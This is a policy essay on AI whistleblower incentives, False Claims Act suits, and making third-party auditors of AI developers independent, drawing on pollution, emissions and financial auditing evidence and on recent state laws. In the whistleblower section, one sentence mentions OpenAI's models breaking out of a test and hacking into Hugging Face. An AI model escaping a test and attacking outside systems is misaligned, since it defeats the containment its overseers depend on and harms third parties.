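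The Supreme Court has not decided whether qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), it held that relators have standing to sue because the government in effect assigns them part of its claim, but it left the Article II question open. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), it confirmed that the government can dismiss a relator's suit even if it joins the case late. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that there were substantial arguments that qui tam is unconstitutional. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should consider the question in a suitable case.

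A year later, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a district judge in Florida, took up the argument in a suit brought by Clarissa Zafirov, who alleged that several medical providers had misrepresented patients' conditions to Medicare (Goodwin, *Eleventh Circuit's Zafirov Decision Leaves Key Constitutional Questions Open*, 2026). Mizelle dismissed the suit, ruling that Zafirov was an officer who had not been properly appointed. No court had previously struck down the Act's qui tam provisions on this ground.

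On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that relators are not officers because they don't hold a continuing position. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected the challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But the Eleventh Circuit sent back to the district court the questions of whether qui tam takes executive power away from the president and whether it prevents the president from ensuring that the laws are faithfully executed. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, so the Supreme Court may still have to decide.

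Defenders of qui tam rely heavily on history, because the first Congress passed several laws that let private people sue for penalties. They also point out that the Justice Department can take over a suit, settle it or have it dismissed. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* observes that this argument about control plays almost no part in the Eleventh Circuit's decision.

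The court's reasoning could matter for other kinds of delegated enforcement. A relator's role lasts for only one case, but if Congress gave a campaign group a permanent right to prosecute AI companies, as Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism might require, the group would look more like the holder of a continuing office. Reward programmes like the SEC's are much safer from an Article II challenge because the agency itself brings the case. State laws are also safer, since Article II limits only the federal government.

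### When an unsafe AI model could be a false claim

A company makes a false claim when it cheats the government out of money. An AI developer that hides an alarming test result and sells the model to the public takes nothing from the Treasury, so an engineer who knows about it has no qui tam case.

The easiest way to change this is through federal contracts. The Justice Department already uses the Act against contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements, as its *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* notes. An agency buying an AI model could require the developer to run specified safety tests before each update, report serious incidents within a few days, and certify with every invoice that it has done both. An engineer who knew the developer had not run the tests could then sue.

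The agency itself would have to take these terms seriously. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that breaking a contract term can support a False Claims Act suit only if the breach is material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the term wasn't material. An agency that depends on one developer's model may well keep paying despite a known breach.

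The Pentagon is the most obvious place to start because it buys frontier models and has long experience with contractor fraud. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would require the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A developer that lied in a required report to keep its contract might be making a false claim. Ignoring the voluntary guidance would not be a false claim unless the developer had told the government it was following it.

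Damages are also a difficulty, because a judge might find that the government lost nothing if the model did what the agency bought it for. A frontier developer that sends 12 false invoices a year would then face at most about $343,000 in penalties, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The contract could solve this by pricing safety work separately. If $5 million of a $50 million contract pays for testing that the developer never does, the tripled damages are $15 million.

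Contract terms can protect the public only indirectly. An agency and ordinary customers often use the same model, so a test the government pays for may also reveal a danger that affects everyone else. But a developer could avoid the terms by making a separate government version or not selling to the government.

A new statute could let private people sue for penalties under an AI safety law, whether or not the government had bought anything. Such suits would work best for violations that a judge can easily recognise, such as failing to report an incident on time. A suit over whether a developer's safeguards were adequate would make the judge settle a question that experts disagree about, and the regulator's few experts would spend months helping with the case.

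### What AI laws offer whistleblowers now

Legislators have so far focused on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. None of the state frontier laws, the main federal bills or the EU's rules offers whistleblowers a share of the penalties.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Reports it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who work on serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law itself |
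| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Violations of the law, among other reports |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Violations of the AI Act |

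California's law also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But its threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the law leaves out most people who work at AI companies. An engineer outside the covered group who happens to discover a danger has to rely on weaker general laws.

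The Illinois law requires an internal reporting process and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report violations of the new law in good faith. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law creates no private right of action, so only the state can seek its penalties. New York's employees rely mainly on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A bill introduced in Utah in 2026 would have added protections for people at frontier developers in that state.

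Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegiSletter's *S. 1792*. Under the bill, a worker who faced retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

The most important part of Grassley's bill is that it covers dangers as well as violations. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, explains that employees can't report a violation if there is no law against what the company is doing. For example, an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models would break out of a test and hack into Hugging Face might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking, and the expected damage might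 have fallen far short of California's threshold. Under Grassley's bill, a reasonable belief that the test posed a substantial and specific danger would be enough.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that even this bill helps people only after they have spoken. The bill makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but companies can still ask employees to sign one, and many employees won't know that it has no force. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is better because it makes imposing such an agreement a violation. One case under this rule led to an $18 million penalty.

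Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect outside testers, who may be unpaid and can lose access to a model if they report something inconvenient. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes covering everyone who has a written agreement giving them access to a system. This coverage would matter a great deal if governments come to rely on private auditors, because an individual auditor might need to report their own firm as well as the developer.

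The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would also bar retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Obernolte in July, would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It doesn't list whistleblower protection among those subjects, so the state protections would probably survive. But protecting people who report violations is less useful if Congress has removed most of the duties that a company could violate.

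Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, which they can do through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. The directive protects more people than the American state laws, including contractors, trainees and volunteers. It offers no reward, and it applies to reports of violations of EU law rather than of dangers in general. The restriction to violations matters less than it does in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can itself be a violation.

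### Rewards when no money was lost

In fraud cases, the reward is a share of the money recovered. An AI safety violation may cause no financial loss, especially if someone reports it before an accident, so there may be no money to recover. The simplest substitute is a share of the penalty. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a central office that would receive tips about AI companies and pay 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanction, as the SEC does. Lawfare suggests similar rewards for reporting export control violations, such as smuggling AI chips, because these also cost the Treasury nothing. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set up such a programme.

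Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty only works if the penalty is about the right size. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

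Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million by reporting a violation and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the tip leads to a sanction. With a 30 percent share, the sanction has to be about $27 million before the expected reward covers that loss. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day, so three days of defiance at the maximum rate would be enough. In the EU, a percentage reward could be too large without a cap, since ten percent of the maximum fine for Alphabet would be more than €900 million.

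Some of the most valuable reports would lead to no penalty, because the developer fixes the problem or because no law prohibits it. A regulator could pay fixed awards for these reports, based on how serious the danger was and how much the report helped. The fees that Illinois will charge large developers could fund such awards. But the regulator would have to judge how bad an accident that never happened would have been, and many people would send speculative warnings in the hope of a payment.

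Money may not be the main thing AI whistleblowers need. Beri and Baker examined 30 randomly chosen cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had moral motives, and money played a part in 27 percent of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 13 percent received death threats. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't show how many more people would have come forward for a reward.

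Still, protecting whistleblowers looks like the better first step. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and giving special visas to foreign whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to leave the country after losing their jobs. They also stress that the office needs enough staff to process tips, which is a problem for a small regulator. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample reported internally first, so good internal channels might resolve some cases before they reach the regulator.

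### Trade secrets and classified work

An AI whistleblower's evidence may consist of model weights, unpublished research or test results that explain how to misuse a model. Federal law allows people to give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, or to include them in a sealed court filing. This exemption doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an AI whistleblower statute should extend it to them.

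Whistleblowers can also avoid copying the most sensitive material. If an engineer tells the regulator that a particular test took place on a particular day and gave an alarming result, the regulator can demand the records itself. This works only if the regulator can compel disclosure and acts before the company can delete the files. The seal in a qui tam case keeps the evidence from the public, but it can also hide a danger for years, so a regulator would need the power to warn others before the case ends.

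Whistleblower suits are harder to bring over classified work. An engineer who adapts a model for an intelligence agency can't show classified files to an ordinary lawyer. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and losing that evidence may end the case. Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Wagner (2026), in *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, reports that an inspector general found that the National Security Agency's agreements left out the language telling people about their right to report wrongdoing. The Trump administration was meanwhile considering a standard agreement for the whole government.

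Engineers on classified projects need a legal way to report to people with the right clearance, such as the agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Those people would also need technical help to understand the report. If the only experts with clearance worked for the agency that bought the model, the report would go to someone with a reason to ignore it.

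## Who chooses and pays the checker

A regulator that delegates will get most of its evidence from auditors and certifiers. In almost every industry, the inspected firm chooses and pays its own checker and can hire a different one next time. PIP, for example, could have replaced TÜV Rheinland.

The traditional answer to this conflict of interest is that auditors with many clients will protect their reputation. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) collects the reasons why this can fail: outsiders may never learn that the auditor was wrong, one client may provide much of its income, and a partner inside a large firm may build a career on pleasing a single client. The first two are likely in the small market for auditing frontier AI models.

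### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the checker comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. Most hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

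Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up numbers. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

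Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the board. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

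- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could audit only a different class of plant, so they didn't compete with the auditors they were checking.
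- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

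Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in 2010 had plants in both groups, and these firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The higher fee alone can't explain much of it either, because the fee rose by 21,000 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 in costs.

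The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution clearly fell, but the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the work, reports a 28 percent reduction, but that figure combines air and water.

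Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's own penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Honest reports made the dirtiest plants expect a heavy penalty, while plants slightly over the limit still had little to fear. An AI regulator that punished only the most extreme violations could likewise get truthful audits and see little improvement among companies with smaller violations.

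The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and auditors who had just experienced a back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at other such plants. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could accept both a generous fee and a bribe.

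The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The research project also paid for the central fund, so nobody had to persuade the plants to pay a levy. The state was convinced anyway, and in 2015 J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced guidelines that required random assignment and double-checking. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a friendly one to a favoured plant, and the plants pay a fixed price.

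### Where the regulator should send its own inspectors

Random selection worked for choosing auditors, but not for choosing which plants to inspect. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the extra visits to be assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

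The board's officials were already good at guessing which plants to inspect. They visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the targeted ones. In a model that Duflo and colleagues fitted to the results, the officials' targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

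For a small regulator, this suggests separate rules for two kinds of visit. Back-checks should be at least partly random, so that they measure how honest the checkers are and keep every checker uncertain about who will be checked. Ordinary inspections should go where officials expect trouble. A captured regulator could use that discretion to avoid inspecting its friends, and some random inspections would help to reveal this.

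The officials still had poor information about pollution, and the model implies that better monitoring would cut emissions further. Truthful audits could supply some of this information. A 40-person AI safety unit can't examine every claim in every developer's audit report, but if it can trust most of the reports, it can spend its time on the two or three claims that look doubtful.

### Supplier factories and car tests

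Evidence from other industries points the same way, although the effects are often smaller. Many large brands pay auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories meet rules on safety, hours and child labour. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers in a Pakistani factory with locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors certified its working conditions.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory in different circumstances:

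- When the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations, 5.9 instead of 6.5 on average.
- When the team included somebody who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 percent fewer.
- Better-trained teams reported more. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.
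- All-female and mixed teams reported 6 to 7 percent more than all-male teams.
- Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be chance.

The effect of who pays looks small compared with the results in Gujarat. One reason may be that the brand nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that paid didn't necessarily control the audit. Since all the auditors worked for the same company, the data can't show what happens when a supplier looks for a more lenient auditor. Nobody repeated the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown.

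Car owners can easily shop around for an emissions test. New York State requires the tests, fixes their price, and licenses thousands of private garages to do them. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair business for years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so one extra competitor lets through about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

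Two details suggest that garages became more lenient to compete for customers. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Having more neighbours also hardly affected leniency towards cars from the 2001 model year onwards, whose results were harder to manipulate than those of older cars. New garages, which struggle to survive, were more lenient under competition than established ones.

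This matters for a government that wants to build a market of AI auditors quickly. New entrants would relieve the shortage of experts, but if developers choose among them, the entrants with the fewest customers will have the most reason to be lenient. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar pattern in finance, where Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that credit ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

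### Financial auditing after Enron

The United States reformed company auditing, its best-known system of private checkers, after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company, and a harsh audit report would have put both fees at risk.

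The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 left companies choosing and paying their auditors, but it restricted the relationship. An auditor may no longer keep an audit client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or do its internal audits, although it may sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. This committee, made up of independent directors, hires and oversees the auditor in place of the managers whose accounts are under review. The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over the audit after five years. An audit firm must also wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer came from its audit team.

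Congress considered making companies change audit firms as well. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour, but the law did not require it. Partner rotation is a weaker remedy because the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

The Act's other main innovation was a back-checker, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. Companies and brokers fund it through mandatory fees. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest every three years. It selects most of the audits it reviews based on risk and some at random.

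The board publishes how often an auditor signed off accounts without enough evidence. These deficiency rates, from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* and the article on preliminary results, rose for years before they began to fall:

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
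| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

In 2025 the rate for the Big Four, which audit about 80 percent of the American stock market by value, fell to 8 percent. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 percent.

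It's unclear how much of this improvement is real. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17 percent. The article says the board hasn't explained the much larger fall, although it published a staff study of the previous year's smaller one. The inspectors can't have become lenient with everybody, given the results for BDO and Grant Thornton. But other countries saw no such improvement. In a survey of audit regulators reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose again in 2025.

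Audit firms object that the rates make their work look worse than it is. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits that the board reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is reassuring about the accounts but less so about the auditors, whose job is to catch inaccurate accounts. A company's accounts can be accurate even if its auditor hardly looked at them.

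Audits in smaller parts of the market look worse. The board found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection programme for these auditors by early 2027.

A body that oversees auditors can be independent of the audit firms and still depend on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. That July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request. Under a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC can dismiss board members at will.

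The board's strongest penalty is also hard to use. Arthur Andersen fell apart in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice, and its conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned, ended its audit business. That left four of the Big Five. If the board banned one of the remaining four, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor that hadn't been selling them consulting services. A firm the market can't do without has less to fear, which lowers L in the formula for an honest checker. An AI regulator with only three competent auditors would have the same problem.

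### Five independence rules and their costs

Governments can attack the conflict of interest at several points, and each rule takes a different lever away from the inspected firm.

| Rule | What the firm can no longer do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the regulator | Pick a lenient checker | Gujarat's pollution audits |
| Pooled fees | Withhold payment or pay extra for a good report | The Gujarat experiment |
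| Fixed terms | Drop a strict checker early or keep a lenient one forever | EU company audits, generally limited to ten years |
| Bans on side business | Reward the checker with other contracts | American company audits |
| Published records | Hide behind a checker that nobody knows is careless | PCAOB inspection reports |

Assignment does the most to protect a checker's independence, because a checker gains nothing from a reputation for leniency if firms can't choose it. It works best when checkers are interchangeable. Any qualified engineer can measure the pollutants in waste water, but a team good at testing whether an AI model helps hackers may know nothing about biological weapons. A regulator could pick at random from only the teams qualified for each test. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where a checker needs time to learn the client's business.

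Developers will also object to giving a company they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. This is a fair concern, since one careless auditor could leak a model's weights. The regulator could set security requirements for accreditation and let a developer reject only one assigned auditor, for stated reasons. It should also leave the final choice to a lottery wherever possible. If officials choose, auditors will try to please them, and a captured regulator can assign the most lenient auditor.

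Pooled fees work only if auditors are assigned. When New York fixed the price of emissions tests but let drivers choose the garage, drivers chose lenient ones. Assignment also needs pooled fees, because an assigned auditor that negotiates its own fee can demand extra for a good report. The regulator then has to set the right price. Auditors may invent results if the price is below the cost of the work, as in Gujarat, and a price that is too high wastes money.

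Suppose ten developers each need a $2 million audit every year, and the regulator back-checks two of the ten at the same price. The pool needs $24 million, so the back-checks add 20 percent to the bill. A levy on the developers could cover all of this without using the regulator's budget, but a levy usually needs legislation, and the developers would lobby over how to share it. Equal shares would be hard on a small company, while shares based on revenue would make the largest developers pay for their competitors' audits. Whoever controls the pool could also weaken the system by underfunding it.

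Fixed terms are easier to introduce, but they do less on their own. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years with the same plant, and they still falsified reports because plants chose their own auditors. A minimum term may be more useful than a maximum one. If a developer can't end a three-year contract early, an auditor that writes a harsh report in the first year keeps the work until the end of the third. Rotation also loses knowledge, since a new auditor understands the client least in its first year. If only three auditors were qualified and they rotated every three years, each would return to the same developer after six years away, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms.

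Bans on side business address the part of the conflict that can grow largest, as it did at Andersen, but they leave the audit fee in place. They can also reduce the supply of checkers. A small company that tests AI models may need the income from advising developers between audits, and may learn from that work where models go wrong. A narrower rule would let it advise developers it doesn't audit, with a waiting period before it switches between roles. The ban should also cover research grants and free computing power, which the Commission's draft rules on experts leave out.

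Publishing each checker's record costs very little, and it gives a good reputation some value. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But the figures are easy to misread. The PCAOB mostly inspects risky audits, so its deficiency rates don't describe a firm's ordinary work. Rates can also differ by chance. If 10 percent of the audits at each of two firms are deficient, and inspectors review 50 audits at each, the published rates will differ by eight points or more about a quarter of the time. An AI auditor that does three audits a year would need many years to build a meaningful record.

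Publishing how often each auditor found serious problems can also backfire, because it would help a developer pick the auditor that finds the fewest. The regulator should instead publish how closely each auditor's findings matched the back-checks. Langenbucher proposes that AI checkers disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client only a compact certificate or score. Outsiders could then compare the auditors' methods without learning the developers' secrets, but developers would also learn which auditors use the easiest tests.

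## American laws and pledges on private audits of AI developers

In 2026, state legislators, members of Congress and the White House all produced plans for private audits of AI developers. Under every plan, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, with no lottery or central fund like Gujarat's. The plans differ in which companies need an audit, whether a government vets the auditor, who sees the report and what happens after a bad one.

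### Regulatory markets

The idea behind several of these plans dates from 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their view, legislatures know too little about AI to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. They proposed a division of labour:

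1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that it expects to achieve this outcome.
3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which they may choose.
4. The private regulators write the detailed rules, develop the tests and inspect their customers.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator whose customers fall short.

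The government delegates inspection and much of the standard-setting to a private regulator of this kind, whereas an auditor checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote.

Competition could make private regulators better than public ones. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the required outcome can charge less and win customers, so it has a reason to invest in new tests. But it could also cut its costs by inspecting less carefully, or win customers by being lenient, as New York's emissions garages did. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the government judges private regulators by results, so a lenient one should eventually lose its licence.

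Judging private regulators by their results works best where results are frequent and easy to count. A government that licensed private regulators for self-driving cars could compare accidents per million miles and soon see which regulators were failing. This is much harder for rare disasters, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. The customers of a careless regulator might cause no disaster for ten years and then cause a terrible one. Until then, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes the expertise it was hoping to do without.

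### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's first draft of SB 813, from March 2025, came close to a regulatory market but would have rewarded developers for certification instead of requiring it. California's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would have submitted its own plan for judging developers, which the Attorney General could accept or reject but not modify. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

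The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the draft, uses the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the draft, the family could not sue either the company or the software's developer for negligence. The committee's staff pointed out that companies using certified models would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could help a victim prove intent.

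The shield would also have worsened the certifier's conflict of interest. To a developer expecting to pay $100 million in injury claims, a certificate that blocks those claims would be worth up to that amount, many times the cost of an inspection. Certifiers would compete for this business, and the harshest penalty they faced under the draft was losing their designation. The committee's staff warned of a race to the bottom.

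Consumer and children's groups opposed the shield and objected to giving private bodies a regulator's powers. They noted that the draft seemed to require the Attorney General to designate at least one organisation even if no applicant was good enough. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify.

Business groups opposed the draft for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" too vague, and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, wanted the state to use established standards bodies and worried that the draft left out the industry's own experts. Its supporters included a group of academics and civil society experts, who argued that AI was changing too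 fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could update standards more quickly.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome this presumption with contrary evidence. The change would have protected developers much less, since victims in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

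The final version of SB 813, which the state Senate approved 37 to 0 and the governor signed on 9 September 2026, no longer contained even the presumption. It lets a court treat an audit that follows the state's standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Consumer Attorneys of California had said courts could do roughly this without a new law.

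The law makes the state's Government Operations Agency, instead of the Attorney General, responsible for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors of AI models or developers. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. It has to consider each applicant's technical staff, risk assessment methods, and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer market rates, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a cybersecurity lapse.

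Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to report what it found at a particular developer. A bad assessment therefore has no automatic consequences. The developer can keep it private and try another IVO, as it can with any voluntary audit.

Legislators met most of the objections from both sides, but this removed the main reason for a developer to take part. Developers may still want a designated IVO's approval to reassure customers or to use as evidence in court. The business groups also gained influence, because the working groups that advise the agency on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' technical advice will be useful, but the agency must make sure that the industry doesn't write the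 criteria for the organizations that check it.

A companion bill, AB 1405, would add a register of AI auditors. In the version that the committee's staff described in April 2025, the Government Operations Agency would enrol auditors and help companies find them. Enrolled auditors could perform audits that state law or regulations require. A company would still need something like an IVO designation to know whether an auditor is competent. California does not yet require frontier developers to have an audit, so there is no demand from them for either scheme.

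### Illinois's compulsory audits

In early July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan). The law made Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

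The audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework.

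Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes no licensing step for auditors. The Illinois law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the developer hiring the auditor judges whether it meets this test. The firm expects few candidates to qualify, because ordinary auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits. It advises developers to start looking now.

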